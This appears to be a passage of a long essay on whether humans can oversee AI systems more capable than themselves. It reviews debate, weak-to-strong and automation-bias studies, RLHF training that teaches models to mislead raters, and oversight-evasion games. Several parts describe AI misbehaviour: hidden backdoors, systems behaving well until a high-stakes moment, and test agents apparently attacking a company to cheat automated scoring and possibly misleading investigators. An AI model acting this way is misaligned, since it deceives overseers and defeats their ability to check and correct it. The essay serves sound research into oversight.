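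In the discussion below the post, one critic replies that this hardly matters when delegating work. If a programmer delivers a program and the client can't tell whether it will stop, the client can send it back and ask for a simpler one. That seems right for most software, but asking for something simpler helps less in an emergency or when the only plans that would work are obscure.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Leike accepts that work can be much harder to evaluate if somebody designed it to deceive. For example, a malicious AI system could hide a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also says that if code isn't safe to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Wentworth's critic accepts that security holes are extremely hard to find, but thinks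 that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about the flaws that nobody points out. A serious flaw is a certificate that a plan is bad, just as the factor 83 is a certificate that 8,051 isn't prime. But no such certificate exists for the claim that a plan has no serious flaws, which an overseer has to believe before approving it. Optimists expect AI critics to find nearly all the serious flaws. Pessimists expect a capable adversary to hide flaws from the critics, or to use flaws that people wouldn't recognise even when a critic showed them.

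How much an overseer can learn from a critic's silence depends on who is right. Suppose that 10% of plans have a serious flaw and that the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds 90% of the flaws, silence reduces the chance that a plan is flawed to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1\%$$

If the critic finds only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. Overseers can estimate the critic's success rate by planting flaws in some plans and counting how often the critic finds them. Leike suggests a similar way to test how well AI helps human evaluators. But overseers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know how to make.

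### No procedure works for every program

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of impossibility result to superintelligence, arguing that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people.

Their proof relies on the same fact as Wentworth's counterexample. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector of harmful programs. For any harmless program $P$, they could write a new program that runs $P$ and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if $P$ stops, so the detector would also reveal whether $P$ stops. No method can do this for every $P$, so a perfect detector is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

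This rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from verifying a particular one. A reader can see at a glance, for example, that a program without loops or calls to itself will stop. A checking procedure can also return "don't know", and an overseer can refuse to run any program the procedure hasn't approved. The overseer will then reject some safe programs, just as a prover–estimator debate rejects some good arguments.

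Even within these theoretical limits, checking a proposed statement about a program is easier than discovering a true one. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows this and proves a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks.

For most AI decisions, undecidability is probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of a definition of what to check for. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo include the warning that "you can only verify what you have specified". Nobody has specified harm to people in a form that a computer could check, and whether a hospital plan helps or harms depends on patients and nurses, who aren't part of any program.

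### Trusting the adviser

An overseer who can't check a decision may still be able to judge the system that made it. The philosophical article *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes the same distinction for human advice. When experts disagree, we can either assess the question ourselves or assess how reliable the experts are. Philosophers have mostly preferred the second approach, because a novice who could settle the question alone wouldn't need the experts.

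The classic treatment of how a novice could choose between two experts is Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which considers five kinds of evidence: how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, how they are rated by qualified people, whether they have interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Several of these work badly for advanced AI systems. A superhuman persuader would argue well for any plan. An ordinary adviser's shareholdings may be on a public register, but a misaligned system's aims are not. Agreement is misleading too, because ten copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Goldman makes this point about followers who repeat whatever their guru says. If a second adviser, $B$, would agree with the first, $A$, whether or not the advice was good, then

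$$\frac{P(B \text{ agrees} \mid A\text{'s advice is good})}{P(B \text{ agrees} \mid A\text{'s advice is bad})} = 1$$

and $B$'s agreement is no evidence at all.

He thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check parts of that record without being experts themselves, because many claims become easy to check with time. A novice can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over their town on a given date decades from now, but they can look up on that day and see whether it happens.

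Suppose, then, that an AI system has advised a central bank on 1,000 routine loans to commercial banks without a serious mistake. The central bank can be 95% confident that the system's rate of serious mistakes on such loans is below about

$$\frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

If a mistake costs £1 million, the expected loss on each loan is at most £3,000, which is easy to accept. Suppose the bank then asks the system, during a panic, whether to guarantee every deposit in the country, where a mistake could cost £100 billion. At the same mistake rate, the expected loss could be as high as £300 million. To bring that down to £3,000, the bank would need evidence of a mistake rate 100,000 times lower, which would take about 100 million decisions without a mistake.

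Even that calculation assumes that the panic differs from the routine loans only in size. If a panic arises once in every 10,000 decisions, a record of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing none. The bank would then have no direct evidence of how the system behaves in a panic, even if its record were perfect. The slides from the University of Waterloo show the same problem in a small program, where one section runs only if a scrambled form of the input equals 10. Testers could try a great many inputs without ever running that section.

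A misaligned system might also give good advice on the routine loans because it is waiting for a decision that matters. If an honest system would have the same perfect record, the bank can't use that record to tell the two apart.

The bank could test the system on past panics such as those of 1931 and 2008, but the system's training data almost certainly includes how they ended. If the bank used invented panics instead, its economists would have to decide which answers were right, and they are asking the system for advice because they can't reliably do that themselves.

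## How well do people judge AI work that exceeds their own skill?

In theory, debate could let a weak judge check a much stronger AI system. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, so researchers study a smaller version by putting judges at a disadvantage. They hide a text from the judges that the AI can read, give them three minutes for a job that needs fifteen, or recruit people who know little about the subject. The researchers choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the judges are right.

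*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes sandwiching, a common design for testing methods of supervising AI. The model's skill falls between that of a non-expert, who can't do the task or supervise the model without help, and that of an expert, who can judge the result reliably. The non-expert supervises the model using the method being tested, and the expert then judges how far the result falls short.

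These experiments need a reliable answer key, which is becoming harder to find for the most capable models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Baker, Cohan and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade these models' answers to leading physics tests and found that some of the evaluations were broken.

### From 38 right to 53 right, out of 92

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft (true) or supported exploratory research (false). The judges picked a statement, read the AI's arguments, and picked again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft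 had never existed.

Some judges read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Others read the arguments of a single copy, which defended the false statement about half the time. This second arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, resembles ordinary use of AI, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

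Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92). With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. If all 92 judges had tossed coins, they would have done at least as well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below 50%, so part of its gain may have been luck. The evidence that debate moved people towards the truth is stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable.

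The consultancy judges did about as well as people who believe everything the adviser tells them. Such people would be right half the time, because the adviser is wrong half the time. In everyday use, an AI adviser is usually right far more often, so trusting it would work better, but an overseer who doesn't know whether a system is misaligned can't count on that.

Having more judges helped. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss their verdicts afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also a useful sign of accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, although they gave only 28% of the verdicts.

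AI judges are cheaper than human judges, but debate didn't consistently make them more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Both models were far more accurate before a debate than people were after one, so they had less room to improve.

### A detective story with two accusers

A judge may also choose the better speaker over the side with the better case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed.

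The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches without changing the facts of the case. They made the speeches longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or kept returning to the facts the judge had heard first. On average, rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which of the four techniques worked.

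Only 30% of the judges could identify which side the researchers had rewritten. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others), so training people to notice such rewriting might help. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Paying attention to physical evidence may improve people's judgment, or better judges may already be more likely to do it.

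Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. A typical rewrite would probably be less persuasive. But nobody tailored the speeches to individual judges, as a system that had worked with the same overseer for a year could.

The judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This could be a serious weakness in debate, or the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The experiment used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

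People seem to use similar shortcuts outside debates. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating answers from language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

### Judges who couldn't see the story

Debate worked much better in earlier experiments, probably because the judges lacked information that a debater could easily supply. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about short stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

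Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Persuasive skill therefore need not threaten oversight if an equally skilled opponent argues for the truth.

In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a larger set of experiments in which weaker AI models judged stronger ones. The tasks included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about a text the judge couldn't see. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. But debate reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only on the hidden-text questions.

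The genuine quotations may explain much of the difference. If one debater claims that the captain left the ship before dawn and the other quotes a line that places him aboard at noon, the judge has something close to proof that the first debater is wrong. Someone judging a mathematical argument or a pension plan may see everything the debaters see and still not know which of them is right.

### Eleven mistakes in fifty statements

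Experts who review the work of current AI models have no answer key. Their accuracy is clearest in mathematics, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether something is a mistake once somebody has found it.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. No substantive error they reported in a main result survived further scrutiny. One apparent error was the reviewer's mistake, caused by software that dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting text from a PDF. The audit covers existing reviews and doesn't reconstruct all ten proofs, so it can't rule out mistakes that every reviewer missed.

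*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes after the tool pointed them out. The preprints' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

The same work describes a case in which AI reviewers failed. GPT-6 Pro repaired an error in a mathematician's AI-assisted proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. All three reviews used OpenAI systems, so they may have been prone to missing the same errors.

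People can misjudge even the small part of a computer-checked proof that they still have to assess themselves. A team translated 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal into formal statements by hand, then reviewed the translations. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them. Seven other journal papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial, so their theorems were false as written.

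The people who wrote and checked these formal statements got more than a fifth of them wrong, and checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the errors. AI also helped people judge the statements during the audits. The team reviewed the AI's reports, fixed the problems and published the dataset, and nobody has found another mistake since.

Outside mathematics, even what counts as a mistake may be unclear. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating six leading models on 413 questions about European executive decisions. They found that even the best models fell short of the standard the work required. They gave GPT-5.5 credit for 58% of the points on a checklist, while an AI judge gave it 51%.

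*EuroExec* concludes that AI judges can't yet match human evaluation on such questions. This may be right, but the study uses the experts' verdicts as its standard, so it can't show where they are wrong. If a model recommended a merger for a good reason that none of the experts recognised, the study would mark it down.

### How training for approval can produce convincing mistakes

The judges' weaknesses can also shape the AI systems they judge. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then adjust the first model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

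The trouble is that people sometimes approve wrong answers. The share of answers they approve is

$$P(\text{right})\,P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right}) + P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If the wrong answers become convincing enough for people to approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is no more accurate. The training process rewards this change just as it would reward better answers. This can happen without the developers or the model intending to deceive anyone.

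Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this happening in an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because human evaluators typically ran only two or three.

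Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, although each passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
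| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct after training in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, the readers did worse than they would have by guessing between the two options. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass every test an evaluator wrote. The programmers spent slightly more time on these programs but still made more mistakes in judging them.

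These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut the passages off so early that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never received the passages, so they couldn't identify right answers. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to be right, and about all it could improve was how convincing the answers sounded.

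When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and made other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

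Wen and colleagues defend their interpretation in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and say they hid the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

The criticism seems right about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally treat such faults as bugs. But the faulty experiment may still be informative about superhuman AI, because an overseer who can't recognise a good plan is much like a reward model that wasn't given the passage. The analogy is imperfect because Wen's model couldn't have found the right answers, whereas a superhuman system often could. Even then, training would reward the right answer over a convincing wrong one only if the raters could tell them apart.

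Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger. They write that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

### When the gap reaches 400 points

Judges do worse as the system they oversee becomes more capable. To estimate how quickly, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If an overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system trying to evade it has rating $E_H$, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

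$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as the AI should win half of their games. One rated 400 points lower should win one game in 11, and one rated 800 points lower should win one in 101. In chess, 400 points roughly separate a strong club player from an international master.

The researchers had AI models play four games. In the party game Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In the others, a judge watches a debate, an inspector looks for a backdoor in a program, and a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company. The researchers rated each model separately as an overseer and as an evader, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

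Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once it plays perfectly. If a model that is trying to evade oversight has reached that last stage, making it more intelligent doesn't make it harder to oversee.

Debate seemed promising for a similar reason. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not, because each faced an equally capable opponent. Attackers planting backdoors gained more from extra ability than the inspectors looking for them did. This was because stronger models produced more backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

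Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in capability. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a still stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

With a total gap of 400 points, overseers had only about a one-in-ten chance of success in three of the games, even with the best number of steps. In debate they had about a one-in-two chance, the same as a judge guessing at random. Larger gaps reduced the chances further.

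These numbers don't show how well people would oversee a superintelligence. All the overseers were AI models, the evaders were playing an assigned role, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure how much people like an answer. The results are stronger evidence that the success rate depends heavily on the type of task than that it is about 10% at any particular skill gap.

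### A weak teacher and a strong student

People might not need to judge every answer well if a capable AI system can learn what they meant from their imperfect judgements. An OpenAI team tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Because no superhuman model was available, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

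They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and the large model learned from those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, the team also trained a copy on correct labels. They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

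If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matched its teacher would have recovered none of it.

The student models usually outperformed their teachers. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, often recovered around half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered up to about 80% when the team also trained it to favor its own confident answers over the teacher's. But the students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

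A likely explanation for the successes is that GPT-4 had already learned much of what it needed for the language tasks, and the labels only had to indicate which task to do. A superhuman system might likewise be able to identify safe medicines already, and people would only need to make clear that they want safe ones.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out two difficulties. GPT-4 had learned from text in which people discuss tasks like those in the experiment, but nobody may ever have written about what a superhuman system would need to judge. A superhuman system might also predict human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 predicted GPT-2's. It could then learn to give the answers that people would approve of, including wrong ones.

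Even if the training works, an overseer has to verify that it did. Burns and colleagues could measure their student models' accuracy because they had the correct answers. A health ministry using a system trained this way could check the system's advice only against its own weaker judgement.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

Most human judges in these experiments lacked facts that somebody else already had. Khan's judges could have settled any question by reading the story, and Carro's could have looked up the history of supersonic aircraft. They already had the concepts they needed, unlike the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner sketch. Burns's small models, though not people, are closer to that reader because they lacked ability and not just information.

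It is harder to test judges who lack a concept, because experimenters need to know the right answer, and they usually know it because they understand the subject. Chess could be an exception, since engines can identify the better of two moves even when no grandmaster knows why it is better. Researchers could have two strong AI systems argue about the moves before a human judge. If judges did well, that would be much stronger evidence for debate than their success with stories that were hidden from them.

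Real overseers would have some advantages over these judges. Liu's participants earned $4.50 and a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, and expected to spend about 15 minutes on the task. A safety regulator could take months, run tests and hire specialists. Wen's readers might have made far fewer mistakes with enough time to finish the passage.

The AI systems in the experiments also had no stake in the verdict. The researchers told them which side to defend, which may have weakened some of their arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This would favor the truth as long as the models' beliefs are accurate and the models have no reason to hide them. But two misaligned systems might both want the judge to approve a bad plan, in which case neither would sincerely argue against it. Engels and colleagues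 left this possibility out of their experiments.

Debaters may learn to exploit a judge even without such aims. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a stronger model through debates before a weaker AI judge, which reduced the model's tendency to win rewards without doing the task properly. But the researchers think that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless they are restricted, for example by limiting their words. Such limits also leave less room to explain a complicated truth.

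## What is human approval worth when the approver has to defer?

If overseers can't reliably judge an AI system's work, they may approve it simply because the system is usually right. The argument's fourth premise is that people will act on choices they can't evaluate. Deferring in this way is often sensible rather than lazy, since an overseer who insists on their own judgement may make worse decisions.

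### 190 disagreements to 40

Suppose a benefits office has to pay or refuse 1,000 claims. An AI system decides 95% of them correctly and an experienced official decides 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the official wrong on 190 claims, and the reverse is true of 40. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

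$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} \approx 83\%$$

If the official overrides the AI every time they disagree, the office's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. On average, it makes between six and seven fewer correct decisions for every ten overrides.

The official's opinion is still useful. When the official and the AI agree, they are right almost 99% of the time, so the claims they disagree on are the ones to check again. If a panel of colleagues settled the 230 disputed claims and got 90% of them right, overall accuracy would rise to 96.7%. But the official would have to decide before seeing the AI's answer, or the two opinions would no longer be independent.

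The official may also know something the AI doesn't. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But in a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who could overrule a statistical prediction found too many exceptions and did worse than the formula.

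### Eight mistakes in ten emergencies

This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a water company makes 1,000 decisions. A mistake costs £1,000 in the 990 routine decisions and £10 million in the ten emergencies. The AI still makes 50 mistakes, but eight of them are in the emergencies. The company's engineer is right 80% of the time in both kinds of decision.

| Whom the company follows | Accuracy | Expected cost of mistakes |
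|---|---|---|
| The AI, always | 95% | £80.0 million |
| The engineer, always | 80% | £20.2 million |
| The AI in routine cases, the engineer in emergencies | 95.6% | £20.0 million |

The AI is still right in 83% of all disagreements. A company that looked only at this figure would forbid the engineer from overriding the AI, which would cost it about £60 million.

A good record on routine loans is a poor guide to performance in a financial panic, and an AI system's mistakes could likewise cluster in emergencies. Emergencies are rare, so a track record includes few of them, and a misaligned system might behave well until one occurs.

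The engineer helps only if they can recognise an emergency and are better than the AI at handling it. If the system is superhuman and shares the company's aims, it will probably be better in emergencies too. The engineer's skill may also fade if they approve routine decisions without thinking about them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who rely on AI could gradually become less able to catch its errors.

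### Hotel reviews and birds

Experiments on people working with AI mostly fit the first calculation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI alone outperformed the person, but when the person alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations.

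One of the experiments shows both effects, since it used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This would explain why human review helped in the bird task. If so, review would work best where people need the AI least, which is a problem for anyone overseeing a superhuman system.

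Most of those AI systems were older kinds that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis*, which the same researchers published in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. The results varied widely, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so a reader of the analysis has to defer to AI too.

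*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found a similar loss in its study of Kickstarter ventures. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, but this fell to 0.67 when the study combined it with the best investor's ranking. The paper warns of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who filters the output of a better forecaster adds mostly noise. However, the study combined the two rankings by formula, and the investor never saw the model's. The result shows that adding a weak forecast to a strong one can make it worse, but it is weaker evidence of what a careful reviewer would do.

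All these studies measure average performance, so they could easily miss the value of a reviewer who gets routine cases wrong but prevents one disaster.

### Right ten times in a row

An overseer who decides case by case when to defer has to notice when the system is wrong. People are often bad at this because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and overlook evidence against it.

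*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

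Training people to be critical doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who received the normal recommendations chose the right main diagnosis 90.5% of the time. For the other group, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations, and accuracy was 76.1%.

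The second group still caught many of the errors. If its doctors did as well as the first group on the other three cases, their score implies that they got roughly 60% of the sabotaged cases right. They would have scored about 45% overall if they had accepted all the wrong advice. Neither this trial nor the mammogram experiment included doctors working without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better without advice.

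Errors of this kind are rare with a more accurate system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI help made pathologists more accurate overall. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the paper attributes the loss of 12 correct diagnoses to pathologists adopting its mistakes. For a hospital, the overall gain in accuracy easily outweighs those losses.

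In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. The paper also reports that explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice. An overseer would therefore be most inclined to defer on the decisions that are hardest to evaluate.

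### Nine times as many changes that nobody read

Even a skilled and suspicious reviewer needs time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before the company adopts them.

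By April 2026 the company had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. In their reviews, people commented on 21% of all pull requests, down from about 39%, and they approved roughly another half without writing anything.

Because the total had also grown so much, about nine times as many changes as before went through without human review. Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

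Carelessness about AI-written code in particular doesn't seem to be the explanation. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the others, and got slightly more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

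The share of changes the company had to undo also did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good enough, or much of the human review had been unnecessary. But these measures are coarse and can miss a security hole or a design that becomes hard to maintain two years later.

Volume affected even an investigation whose sole purpose was to understand what AI systems had done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring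 worked, so that they could cheat it.

The researchers had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them at 250 words a minute would take

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 750{,}000}{250 \times 60} = 65{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers instead gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to check samples of it, but the analysis was long and often hard to understand, and they write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

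The investigators knew that relying on AI agents for analysis was risky. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of records. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

But they would have learned far less if they had refused to defer, since they say an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time without AI. They also told readers how much they had deferred and why doing so might have led to mistakes. Someone who sees only a minister's signature on an AI system's plan doesn't get that warning.

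### What European law asks of the overseer

Many governments respond to these problems by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can get credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

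These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a later law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An AI system that advised ministers on designing a pension reform would probably not be on the list.

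Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to follow the reasons for each decision, and its effect depends largely on what it means to interpret an output "correctly". A bank can comply easily if the overseer only has to know that "0.8" means an 80% risk of default, but then the rule does little to catch bad decisions. If the overseer has to be able to tell when the 80% is wrong, nobody may be able to comply when the system estimates risk much better than people do.

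Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise systems governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit the evidence to public review.

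His criticism is strongest where people do worse than the machine, as with the hotel reviews. A human reviewer can be a real safeguard on tasks that people do better, as with the birds. The power to stop a system is also valuable when its failure is obvious, even if the person who holds that power understands little about how the system works.

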